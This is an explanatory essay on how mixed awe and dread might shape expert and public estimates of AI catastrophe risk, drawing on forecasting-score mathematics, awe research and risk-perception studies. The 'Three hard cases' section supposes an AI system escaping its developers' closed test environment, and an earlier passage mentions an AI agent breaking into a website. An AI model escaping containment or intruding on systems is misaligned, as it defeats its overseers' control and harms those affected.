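# How mixed awe and dread shape expert and public judgments of AI risk

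## What it would mean for feelings to distort an estimate of AI risk

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or something close to it. In September 2026, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about P(doom) were rising after a public warning from the AI company Anthropic. A month later, Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* and cited Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford suspects that people make such numbers up. Many people who discuss the danger also say that AI amazes and frightens them, and psychologists have found in other fields that feelings can change how likely a danger seems. A person's stated P(doom) might therefore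 partly reflect their feelings, rather than only their evidence.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written about both the feelings and the risk estimate. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI's recent progress as a "crescendo of wonders and terrors". The wonders include an AI model's part in solving the Navier-Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize. He feels the terror when he puts his children to bed and wonders what sort of future they can have.

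Aaronson gave his estimate of about 2% in March 2023, after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at only 2%. Aaronson had never said that. He had said that he might accept a risk as high as 2% in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and some readers mistook the risk he would accept for the risk he expected. In his reply, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson wrote that his estimate depended on how the question was phrased. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century at far more than 2%, and he expected AI to play some part in any such event. His estimate of about 2% was for the narrower possibility that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction.

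In the same post, Aaronson answers friends who kept asking why he wasn't more terrified. He calls the question emotional and gives what he calls an emotional answer. He spent his childhood fighting school bullies, and being told to fear an alien mind for being clever sounded to him like what the bullies demanded. His loyalty to clever minds may have lowered his 2% estimate. But he also offers arguments, such as his doubt that a very intelligent system would keep a foolish goal, and a reader can't tell what estimate those arguments alone would have produced.

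### Probability, severity, worry and support for action

A judged probability is the number a person gives for how likely an event is. Surveys and news stories often fail to separate it from how bad the event would be, how much the person worries about it, and what the person wants done.

Risk combines severity and probability, so a small probability of something terrible can matter a great deal. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be a thousandth of the world's population, or more than eight million. The result is the same whether the probability starts at 40% or at 1%, so Gowers can support the work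 without settling on an estimate.

A feeling of worry doesn't correspond to any fixed number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this description bewildered experts, and say they would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

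People can also support action on AI risk without thinking catastrophe is more likely than not. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares argue at Harvard that advanced AI threatens human survival. The survey asked how probable it is that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies proceed largely unimpeded, and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93% agreed beforehand that it should be a priority, but only 57% put the probability at 40% or higher. So at least 36% put the probability below 40% and still agreed. Because the audience chose to attend, these percentages can't be generalized to other people, but they do show that the two answers can differ.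 The survey also asked how confident people were in their probability estimates, but it did not ask about fear.

A poll showing that frightened people want stricter rules for AI doesn't establish whether fear changed how likely they think an AI disaster is. They may consider a disaster no more likely than other people do, but care more about avoiding it. Fear may also change a probability's decision weight (how much it counts in a choice) without changing the probability they state.

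### Feelings about AI and feelings from elsewhere

Psychologists distinguish between integral feelings, which come from the thing a person is judging, and incidental feelings, such as a passing mood, which come from something else. In a judgment about AI, unease at news that an AI agent has broken into a website is integral, while gloom after a family quarrel is incidental. Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues (2016) note in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that researchers have seldom studied the two together, but anyone estimating P(doom) probably has some of each.

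The source of a feeling matters. A family quarrel has no bearing on what AI will do, so any rise it causes in someone's estimate of AI risk is an error. Integral feelings are harder to judge, since a person may be uneasy about AI because of something they have learned about it. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, conclude from 35 years of research that emotions drive decisions in predictable ways, harmful in some cases and beneficial in others. The best-known account of how integral feelings work is the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels.

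Unpleasant feelings such as dread can also lower a person's estimate of AI risk, or keep them from forming one. Gowers says that part of him had resisted thinking about extinction because believing there was a 30% chance of it within five years would bring moral duties he preferred to avoid. He wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face if he then did nothing.

### Distortion and how to detect it

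Feelings distort an estimate of AI risk when they move it away from what the person's evidence supports. If the evidence supports 4% and feelings lead the person to say 10%, the distortion is six percentage points upward. But nobody can observe the figure that the evidence supports. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", meaning that estimates of extinction from AI rest on neither a record of similar events nor a tested model. They did not measure anyone's feelings. If they are right that estimates lack this basis, there is no agreed figure from which to measure a distortion.

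A high number is no proof of one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the chance a reader should believe is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, and the reader should believe a figure about a thousand times higher than the report's. An outsider might think this reader is panicking, even though the correction comes entirely from arithmetic.

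A change in someone's estimate doesn't prove that feelings distorted it either. After the Harvard talk, the audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The audience had just listened to an hour of arguments, which are a kind of evidence. They may also have been frightened or, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. A before-and-after survey can't show which of these influences changed their estimates.

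An experiment that randomly assigns feelings can show whether those feelings change estimates of AI risk. The experimenter gives everyone the same facts about AI, puts a randomly chosen half into a state of fear or awe, and then asks everyone for a probability. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, a reliable difference between their answers must come from what the experimenter did. This works well for incidental feelings, which have a source unrelated to AI, such as a frightening film about a mountaineering accident. It works less well for integral feelings, which are about AI itself. A video that makes people marvel at AI usually does so by showing what AI can do, so a viewer who then raises an estimate may have learned something. Even a clean experiment measures only the difference between the groups' estimates, and both could be far from the truth.

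Researchers can also check a person's answers against each other, without manipulating feelings or waiting. Someone who gives 10% for human extinction by 2100 must give 90% for no extinction by then, and no more than 10% for extinction by 2050. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong. Aaronson's different answers to different phrasings pass this check, since each phrasing described a different event. But passing proves little, because a terrified person who says 60% for extinction and 40% for survival is also consistent. Inconsistency may come from haste or trouble with percentages, so it points to feelings only if it increases as the feelings get stronger.

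The remaining test is to wait and score the forecasts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Good forecasters also need discrimination, which *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* defines as giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

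The Brier score, which dates from 1950, reflects both qualities. For a forecast f and an outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is (f − o)², and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The Forecasting Research Institute complains in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that these scores are hard to read. At the time, superforecasters (generalists selected for an excellent record on short-range questions) led its leaderboard with 0.086, and the best language models had 0.103. Taking square roots converts those scores to typical misses of about 29 and 32 percentage points.

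One outcome says little about skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana, in which the forecaster who was certain of a Brazilian win gets the best score once Brazil has won. Over many forecasts the luck averages out. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the score to expect is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

A forecaster's expected Brier score on a question is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, plus a term that is the same for every forecaster. A distortion of ten percentage points therefore adds 0.01 per question on average, which will be detectable once enough questions have resolved.

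Squaring forecast errors makes it hard to tell forecasters of rare events apart. If one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, they disagree a hundredfold, but their squared errors will be nearly the same whether or not it happens.

| Forecast | Brier score if it does not happen | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |

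If the catastrophe does not happen, their scores differ by less than 0.0001. On an ordinary question, forecasting 30% rather than 29% for something that does not happen changes the score by 0.0059, about sixty times as much. A trivial difference in forecasts about an election or a football match can therefore hide a hundredfold exaggeration of a rare danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take to detect the exaggeration. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never going below 1%. Being 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher would take on the order of a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The logarithmic score also has no limit on its penalty for giving too low a probability,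 and a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets minus infinity. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that someone unsure of a small chance does best to report the high end of the range.

Their figures assume that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and that only about one question in a hundred concerns a chance below 1%. Their conclusion that such overestimates are "empirically undetectable" is too strong for rare events that can be observed in large numbers. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent accidents and those forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the accidents happens.

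Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored against a series of outcomes. Nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and forecasts of 1% and 0.01% would both score very well if the date passed safely. Even a long run of safe years is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone looking back at the record must live in a world that survived. Ord and colleagues make this point about physics experiments that might destroy the Earth. They suggest testing a theory of disaster on the smaller, more common disasters it predicts. For AI, this would require some agreement about which accidents are small versions of an extinction-level disaster.

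People who forecast well on other questions may not forecast AI risk well. Luke Muehlhauser, in a literature review cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found no good data on long-range forecasters and could not tell whether short-range skill carries over. Forecasters may also behave differently when nobody will ever check their answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament in which the participants most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The tournament organizers connect this with the lower risk of embarrassment when forecasts are about the distant future.

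### The argument in four premises

"AI catastrophe" here means an outcome of advanced AI that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. The argument that awe and dread distort forecasts of such a catastrophe has four premises.

1. AI evokes awe and dread in the same people.
2. These feelings change the probabilities that those people state.
3. The change does not follow the evidence.
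4. Some method of forecasting can reduce it.

Awe here is the feeling evoked by something too vast for one's present understanding to take in, and dread is fear of what is to come. Read strictly, the first premise is about people who feel both at once, rather than people who alternate between them. The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, that AI's recent results leave him discombobulated some days and exhilarated on others. If feelings affect estimates, someone like that might give a different P(doom) on different days, while someone with steadily mixed feelings might give the same distorted estimate every time.

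The second premise concerns only the causes of stated probabilities. Someone can accept it but reject the third by arguing that fear of AI is a sound response to what AI has done, so an estimate that rises with the fear rises for good reason. The third premise doesn't specify a direction. Fear might raise an estimate or, as with Gowers, make a person unwilling to look, and awe might do either. The fourth requires a method that removes only the unwarranted part of the change.

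## Awe, and awe mixed with fear

Most psychologists who study awe use the two-part definition in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (Keltner and Haidt, 2003). A person feels awe when they perceive something vast that doesn't fit their understanding of the world. Keltner and Haidt call this misfit a "need for accommodation", a term from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. In Piaget's theory, people accommodate an experience when they change their beliefs to make room for it, rather than assimilating it into what they already believe.

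Something can be vast without being physically large. *Awe as a Meaning-Making Emotion* (Ihm, Paloutzian and colleagues) gives the explanatory power of the theory of natural selection as an example, and an AI system's abilities could be vast in the same sense. A person can also feel the need to change their beliefs without managing to do it. After watching an AI system do something they thought impossible, they may know that their old view of machines was wrong but have no new one to replace it. They would then have little to base a P(doom) estimate on.

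The definition doesn't specify whether awe is pleasant. Keltner and Haidt list five further judgments that affect how pleasant it is: whether the source of the awe seems threatening, beautiful, exceptionally skilled, virtuous or supernatural.

### Surprise, admiration and wonder

Like awe, surprise calls for some rethinking, but its cause can be trivial, such as a magician pulling a coin from a child's ear. Admiration is a response to skill or character, and it may fit what a person already believes. A programmer who admires an AI model for writing tidy code may see no reason to rethink what machines can do, and so no reason to change an estimate of AI risk.

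Wonder is much closer to awe. Ihm and colleagues trace the psychology of awe back to Nico Frijda, who in 1986 distinguished wonder from the surprise that humans share with many other animals. Frijda described wonder as passive, receptive attention, in which the eyes wander as if to take in as much as possible. Researchers don't always separate wonder from awe, and one common emotion questionnaire has a single item for "awe, wonder, astonishment". In ordinary use, though, people can wonder at something small and harmless, while awe often includes some sense of being in the presence of something greater.

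Awe also looks different from other pleasant emotions. People in awe raise their eyebrows, widen their eyes, drop their jaws and breathe in, rather than smile, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *All About Awe*.

### How psychologists measure awe

Asking people whether they felt awe works badly, because they may not mean what researchers mean by the word. Yaden, Kaufman and colleagues (2018), in *The development of the Awe Experience Scale (AWE-S)*, therefore built a questionnaire that never uses the word. They asked 501 American adults to write about a recent moment of intense awe and then rate 61 statements about it from 1 to 7. They used factor analysis to group statements that people tended to rate alike, found six groups, and kept five statements from each.

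They then gave the 30 statements to another 636 people. The six groups fitted the new answers far better than a single overall factor, scoring 0.905 against 0.481 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The table gives one statement from each group. Its last column shows each group's correlation with feeling stressed, nervous or overwhelmed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Part of the experience | Example statement | Correlation with stress |
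|---|---|---|
| Altered sense of time | "I noticed time slowing" | 0.15 |
| Smaller sense of self | "I felt my sense of self shrink" | 0.13 |
| Connectedness | "I had a sense of complete connectedness" | −0.06 |
| Vastness | "I perceived vastness" | −0.07 |
| Physical sensations | "I had chills" | 0.14 |
| Need for accommodation | "I felt challenged to understand the experience" | 0.22 |

None of the 30 statements is about fear or danger, so a high score could come from a sunset or an earthquake. Fear had almost no correlation with the total score (0.07), but people who reported more fear found the experience harder to take in (0.18) and less vast (−0.14). Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that fear of AI has more to do with not understanding it than with a sense of its scale.

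This evidence comes mostly from happy memories. On a 7-point scale from negative to positive, people rated their experiences 6.34 on average, and natural scenery was the most common cause. A study of awe at AI would have to measure fear separately and look for people whose awe wasn't pleasant.

### Burke's sublime and Otto's holy

Yaden and colleagues note that writers once linked awe to fear much more openly. In *A Philosophical Enquiry into the Origin of Our Ideas of the Sublime and Beautiful* (1757), the Irish philosopher and politician Edmund Burke argued that the sublime has its source in terror. He thought that danger is simply terrible when it is too close, but can delight at a certain distance. In *The Idea of the Holy* (1917), the German theologian Rudolf Otto described the holy as a mystery that makes people tremble and also fascinates them, even without a safe distance.

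These accounts lead to different expectations about AI. If Burke is right, people can enjoy AI's power only while disaster seems remote, so mixed feelings should be rarest among those with the highest P(doom). If Otto's account carries over from religion, people who think disaster is close could remain as fascinated as anyone.

### Does fear replace the pleasure of awe or join it?

Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The dark side of the sublime*, found support for the idea that vast, complex and threatening things, such as tornadoes and terrorist attacks, evoke a more negative variant of awe. *Facilitative effect of awe on cooperation*, a later paper that summarizes their work, links negative awe to more fear and anxiety, a weaker sense of personal control and a stronger sense that the situation is in control. Negami, who writes about awe-inspiring buildings, notes that both kinds of awe make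 people feel smaller, but threat-based awe makes them feel more afraid and powerless.

Keltner describes how awe can become mixed with fear in *Seeking a Science of Awe*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist. He was backpacking in the mountains with his daughter when a huge storm came in. At first the clouds left them awestruck, but then lightning began striking nearby and the feeling became what Keltner calls "dark awe". He estimates that about a quarter of awe experiences are like this, and says they lack the positive side.

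Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang (2022) argue instead, in *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe*, that threat-based awe is a mixed emotion, in which people feel awe and fear together. In five studies with 1,140 people, they compared it with fear, positive awe, pride and happiness. They used three measures of mixed feelings, including a grid that records positive and negative feelings separately, and found that people feeling threat-based awe had both. Threat-based awe also differed from plain awe and plain fear in how vast and how pleasant its cause seemed, and in how far circumstances seemed to be in control.

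The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than the two theories. Gordon and colleagues showed that threat-based awe is more fearful than other awe, but a person can be more afraid and still be enthralled. Researchers can only tell whether the pleasure has gone by measuring it separately from the fear, as Chaudhury and colleagues did. Even Keltner doesn't think all frightening awe is purely negative. In the same interview, he recalls watching his brother die as beautiful and full of both love and terror, and says a lot of awe is like that.

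Another study suggests that threat and awe can rise together. In *Strengthened social ties in disasters*, people recalled an experience of either threat-based or positive awe, then rated how much threat and how much *ifu*, a Japanese word for awe, they had felt. Those who recalled threat-based awe gave higher ratings of both threat (6.25 versus 4.93) and *ifu* (7.66 versus 6.74). *Ifu* itself connotes some fear, which may explain part of the difference in *ifu* ratings. Nature caused 184 of the 244 threatening experiences, and the list of causes had no category for technology.

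The disagreement matters for AI because the two views predict different effects on P(doom). If fear removes the pleasure of awe, then people who feel threat-based awe at AI should judge its risks much as other frightened people do. If the pleasure remains, it may offset some of the fear through the affect heuristic.

### How a grid separates mixed feelings from indifference

Someone with strong mixed feelings about AI and someone who doesn't care about it can give the same answer to a survey question. In *Mixed feelings*, Schneider and Schwarz (2017) give the example of a pecan pie, which a person may love for its taste and dislike for its calories. On a single scale from very negative to very positive, that person may choose the middle to reflect both reactions, and a person with no feelings about pie will choose the middle too.

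The mistake has affected research. Psychologists often evoke emotions with a standard set of pictures, some of which earlier raters had placed in the neutral middle of a single scale. When researchers asked about positive and negative reactions separately, people reported having both.

The remedy is to take two ratings, P for positive feeling and N for negative feeling, each starting at "not at all". Schneider and Schwarz give a formula that combines them into one measure of how mixed the feelings are:

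A = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

The first part increases with the strength of the feelings, and the second subtracts the difference between them. The examples below use invented ratings from 0 to 4.

| Feelings about AI | P | N | Answer on a single scale (P − N) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly mixed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strongly mixed | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Delight only | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
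| Fear only | 0 | 4 | −4 | −2 |

The Evaluative Space Grid, which Chaudhury and colleagues used, records positive and negative feeling with one mark on a square. Positive feeling increases along one axis and negative feeling along the other. An indifferent person marks the corner where both are lowest, and a person with strong mixed feelings marks the opposite corner. Every point on the diagonal between those corners would look neutral on a single scale from negative to positive.

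A single mark can't rule out that the person alternated between the two feelings. Someone who was thrilled by AI in the morning and afraid of it in the afternoon might mark the mixed corner to sum up the day. Researchers could detect such shifts by asking for repeated marks while the person watches or reads something.

Schneider and Schwarz also describe a way to track feelings over a much shorter time, in which people choose between "positive" and "negative" on a screen while a computer records the path of the mouse. When their feelings are mixed, they take longer and the path bends toward the answer they don't choose. Some people move quickly toward one answer and then correct themselves, which suggests that their two reactions came one after the other.

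Mixed feelings also differ from uncertainty. A biologist can be sure that AI will help cure diseases and equally sure that it's dangerous. Being torn between awe and fear therefore doesn't imply a P(doom) near 50%, or vice versa.

Public statements of mixed feelings are not always reliable. Schneider and Schwarz report that people sometimes exaggerate their ambivalence on controversial subjects to make a good impression. An AI executive who tells an interviewer that the technology is both thrilling and terrifying may mean it, but also has reason to sound balanced.

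Mixed feelings are often unpleasant, especially when people must choose. If the matter isn't important to them, they may resolve the conflict by considering only the good side or only the bad. If it is important, they tend to think more carefully, which can leave them even more conflicted. Asking for one P(doom) figure could therefore push people with the same mixed feelings in opposite directions, or make them weigh the evidence better.

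### Three hard cases

A family watches from a hill several miles away as a vast tornado, dangerous to anyone in its path, moves off. Their awe is threat-based if they also feel some fear, and ordinary if they feel only exhilaration, however dangerous the tornado is. Researchers can't tell which kind of awe people feel from the object alone, so they have to ask. They also can't infer much from the family's fear about how likely the family thinks harm is. The family could be trembling and still put their chance of being hurt near zero. Similarly, a person who feels threat-based awe at AI may have a low P(doom).

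Awe depends on how far something exceeds what a person expected, so it can fade even as the thing becomes more powerful. When IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it may have awed people who thought chess required a human mind. Today's chess engines are far stronger, but a player who regularly practices with one probably feels admiration at most. If awe raises people's estimates of AI risk, those estimates could fall as people get used to AI, even if the danger is growing.

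Suppose an AI system solves a famous open problem in mathematics and, in the same week, escapes its developers' closed test environment. A mathematician might feel awe at the proof and fear at the escape. If she thinks of these as separate events, her feelings have different objects, and she may alternate between them as her attention shifts. If she thinks a talent for finding solutions nobody foresaw explains both events, she feels threat-based awe, because the same ability awes and frightens her at once. A colleague who had expected the proof might feel only admiration for it, along with fear at the escape, and so have mixed feelings about the system without any awe.

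If a survey's only question were "How do you feel about AI?", both mathematicians could give the same answer. A better survey would have separate questions about the proof, the escape and the system, and would measure both awe and fear for each.

### Experiments on awe and reasoning

The main experiments on how awe changes thinking used landscapes and nature films, and none had participants estimate the probability of a danger. Any claim about how awe affects estimates of AI risk is therefore an inference from research on other topics.

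Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010) tested whether awe changes how people respond to arguments. According to the Association for Psychological Science, students wrote about an experience that had made them feel one of six positive emotions, such as seeing a sweeping view for the first time. They then judged a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. Every student read the same number of arguments, but some got vague ones designed to be weak and others got detailed ones designed to be strong. Students feeling most of the other emotions were easily persuaded by either kind. Those feeling awe found the strong arguments far more persuasive than the weak ones.

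If awe works this way with AI, people who feel it should raise their P(doom) when they hear good arguments for catastrophe and be less likely to raise it when they hear bad ones, so awe would make their judgments less distorted. But the students' awe came from a view that had nothing to do with exams. People may find it harder to judge an argument about AI coolly when AI is also the source of their awe.

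In *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*, Valdesolo and Graham (2014) found that awe had a less helpful effect. It strengthened belief in the supernatural in three of their five studies, including belief in God and in supernatural control of events. In the other two, it made people more likely to see intention in patterns. For example, students who had watched an awe-inspiring nature video were more likely to think that a person had composed a string of random digits. Valdesolo and Graham concluded that awe made people less tolerant of uncertainty, and that people eased this discomfort by believing someone was responsible for events.

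This effect could raise or lower people's estimates of AI risk. Many arguments for catastrophe depend on an AI system pursuing goals of its own, so people who are quick to see purpose may find those arguments more convincing and raise their estimates. Belief that God controls events might reassure them instead. People who can't tolerate uncertainty may also prefer an answer near 0% or 100% to one like 20%. Seeing purpose in an AI agent that makes and carries out plans may be correct, unlike seeing an author behind random digits.

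In later experiments, Valdesolo and colleagues found that the effect of awe depended on what people already believed. According to the British Psychological Society, they first had 127 students rate their religious beliefs and then watch one of three five-minute videos: sweeping landscapes from the BBC series *Planet Earth*, comic animal clips, or an ordinary news item from 1959. Valdesolo reports in Scientific American's *How Awe Shapes Views of Science* that awe weakened belief in science among theists but not among non-theists, and that a second experiment gave the same result. Awe could also draw non-religious people toward less credible scientific theories that stressed order over randomness.

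Awe at AI might similarly push people toward whichever orderly story they already favor. One person might become surer that progress will solve everything, and another that disaster is inevitable. Their average estimate could stay the same even as their views moved far apart. An experiment on awe and P(doom) should therefore record people's earlier views and compare the spread of their answers as well as the average.

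Ihm and colleagues suggest that people may cling more tightly to their worldview when something conflicts with it slightly, but may revise it when the conflict is severe. In one of their studies, people described a past experience of positive awe, negative awe, amusement, relaxation or fear. Those who wrote about either kind of awe were more likely to describe a lasting change in their worldview or identity. These were memories, though, and people may be more inclined to call an experience awe if it changed them.

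In *Oh, the Things You Don't Know* (2019), the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres reported that awe makes people more aware of gaps in their knowledge and more interested in science. That should make them less confident in their judgments of AI risk, so someone who had put the risk at 1% might raise that estimate, and someone who had put it at 95% might lower it. Intolerance of uncertainty would push both toward the extremes.

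Evidence about humility gives this idea mixed support. Racioppa (2022) found that intellectual forms of humility predicted awe better than social ones did, but this correlation doesn't show that awe makes people humbler. FORRT's *Awe and humility*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Bertrand and colleagues (2024) failed to reproduce an effect of awe on humility. People in the awe and neutral groups disclosed similar ratios of strengths to weaknesses.

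Awe can make uncertainty easier to bear. UC Riverside (2019) reported that in experiments by Rankin, Andrews and Sweeny, brief experiences of awe made people feel better while they waited for uncertain news. Awe at AI might likewise make people worry less about how it will turn out without changing how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Valdesolo and Graham repeated their own effects within their five studies, but later replication attempts have raised doubts about their results. Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026), in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, tried to reproduce some of the best-known effects of awe and generally failed. They tested Valdesolo and Graham's finding about intention, along with findings that awe makes people more helpful and improves their well-being. They evoked awe with videos, writing and virtual reality, both online and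 in the laboratory. These were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different methods, so some may have failed because the methods had changed. To investigate the failures, the team also ran three online direct replications, which follow the original methods as closely as possible. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the failures, since the team included Yaden and Chirico, who both worked on the AWE-S.

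Research on perception also casts doubt on the idea that people under threat or uncertainty are quick to see agents that aren't there. Szymanek (2024) did not find that people falsely detect agents more often when they expect the agents to be dangerous. In *I see moving people*, participants looked for human movement in noisy patterns of dots. As the noise increased, they became more likely to miss a person who was there than to see one who wasn't. Neither study was about awe, but together with the failed replications they give reason not to assume that awe raises P(doom) by leading people to imagine purpose in machines. The finding that awe helps people tell strong arguments from weak ones was not one of the three that Graziosi and colleagues tried to reproduce.

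## Dread and the affect heuristic

Most experiments on awe have used landscapes or memories, but research on dread began with technology. In the 1970s, many laypeople rated nuclear power as far riskier than experts did, and psychologists set out to learn what people meant by "risky". In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) had people rate many hazards on many qualities and looked for patterns in the ratings. Researchers call this the psychometric method, and they call the most important pattern dread. In this technical sense, a hazard scores high on dread if people see it as catastrophic, fatal and hard to control, as well as frightening.

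### How the psychometric method works

The first participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged the risk of dying from each one, and others judged its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with a risk score of 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the safest. Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales for qualities such as how voluntary, how new and how deadly the risk was.

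Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The table gives some of the participants' average ratings for three technologies.

| Quality | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (7 = most) | 5.08 | 3.04 | 3.86 |
| Controllable by those exposed (7 = most) | 2.19 | 4.41 | 3.52 |
| Kills many people at once (7 = most) | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.01 |
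| Dreaded (7 = most) | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Fatal when something goes wrong (7 = most) | 5.71 | 4.68 | 3.19 |
| Delayed (7 = most) | 4.39 | 2.23 | 5.74 |
| Overall risk (safest item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Ratings on different scales often go together. In the 2013 study, the hazards that people rated as most dreaded were also the ones they thought likeliest to be fatal (a correlation of 0.75), hardest to control (0.70) and likeliest to kill many people at once (0.68). Factor analysis reduces overlapping scales like these to a few underlying scores. With two factors, it approximates the average rating of hazard h on scale s as

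rating(h, s) ≈ average(s) + L₁(s) · D(h) + L₂(s) · U(h).

D(h) and U(h) are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The loadings L₁(s) and L₂(s) measure how strongly the scale reflects each factor. The researchers name each factor based on the scales that have large loadings on it.

In the 1978 study, ratings of how catastrophic, fatal and dreaded a risk was loaded heavily on one factor, which the researchers named dread. The other factor, which they named unknown risk, combined ratings of how new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood a risk was. Fox-Glassman and Weber found two similar factors 35 years later, though lack of control and lack of choice now contributed more to dread. People also ranked the 30 hazards by risk in much the same order as before (a correlation of 0.83). Sokolowska and Rey (2025) added newer concerns such as global warming and fake news, and again found the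 two factors in the average ratings. Researchers have since applied the method to AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) used it with 71 scenarios in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*.

### What a dread score predicts

Dread predicts how risky people think a hazard is. In *Rating the Risks*, a follow-up study by the same research group, the overall risk ratings of students and League members could be calculated almost perfectly from their average ratings of dread and lethality and their average estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Experts' risk ratings closely followed annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

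Dread also predicts what people want done, though the evidence for this is less consistent. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that people wanted stricter regulation of hazards with higher dread scores. Participants in both psychometric studies said how many times safer each hazard would have to be for them to find it acceptable, on the understanding that an unacceptable risk called for serious action such as legislation. In the 1978 study, this number rose with perceived risk, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In the 2013 study, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.19, which are not statistically distinguishable from zero with 30 hazards. The Americans in the later study rated handguns the riskiest hazard but, on average, found their current level of risk acceptable.

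People can give a technology a high dread score or a high overall risk rating without judging an accident likely. In *Rating the Risks*, participants estimated how many people nuclear power would kill in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A technical study at the time had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. The comparison is rough, because participants may have counted later deaths from cancer. But participants' expectations of disaster accounted for much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high risk rating and its annual death toll. They were rating how bad an accident could be, and they may have agreed with the engineers that one was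 unlikely.

The same problem would arise with AI. An AI catastrophe is involuntary and enormous by definition, so it should score near the top on dread however likely it is. Two people who put its probability at 1% and 50% could give it the same ratings on all nine scales.

A high dread score also doesn't show that the person who gave it is afraid. Raters use the dread scale to judge whether people in general can think about a hazard calmly or dread it as a gut reaction. An AI researcher who isn't afraid of AI could still give it a 7 because everyone else seems worried. The dread factor also includes beliefs about consequences, such as whether an accident would be fatal. If people who score AI high on dread also have a high P(doom), the belief that AI could kill everyone may have produced both.

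### Sjöberg's objection

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the psychometric factors explain much less than they seem to. He estimated that they account for only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' risk ratings. Studies that report higher figures average each hazard's ratings across people before the analysis, which removes most of the disagreement that needs explaining.

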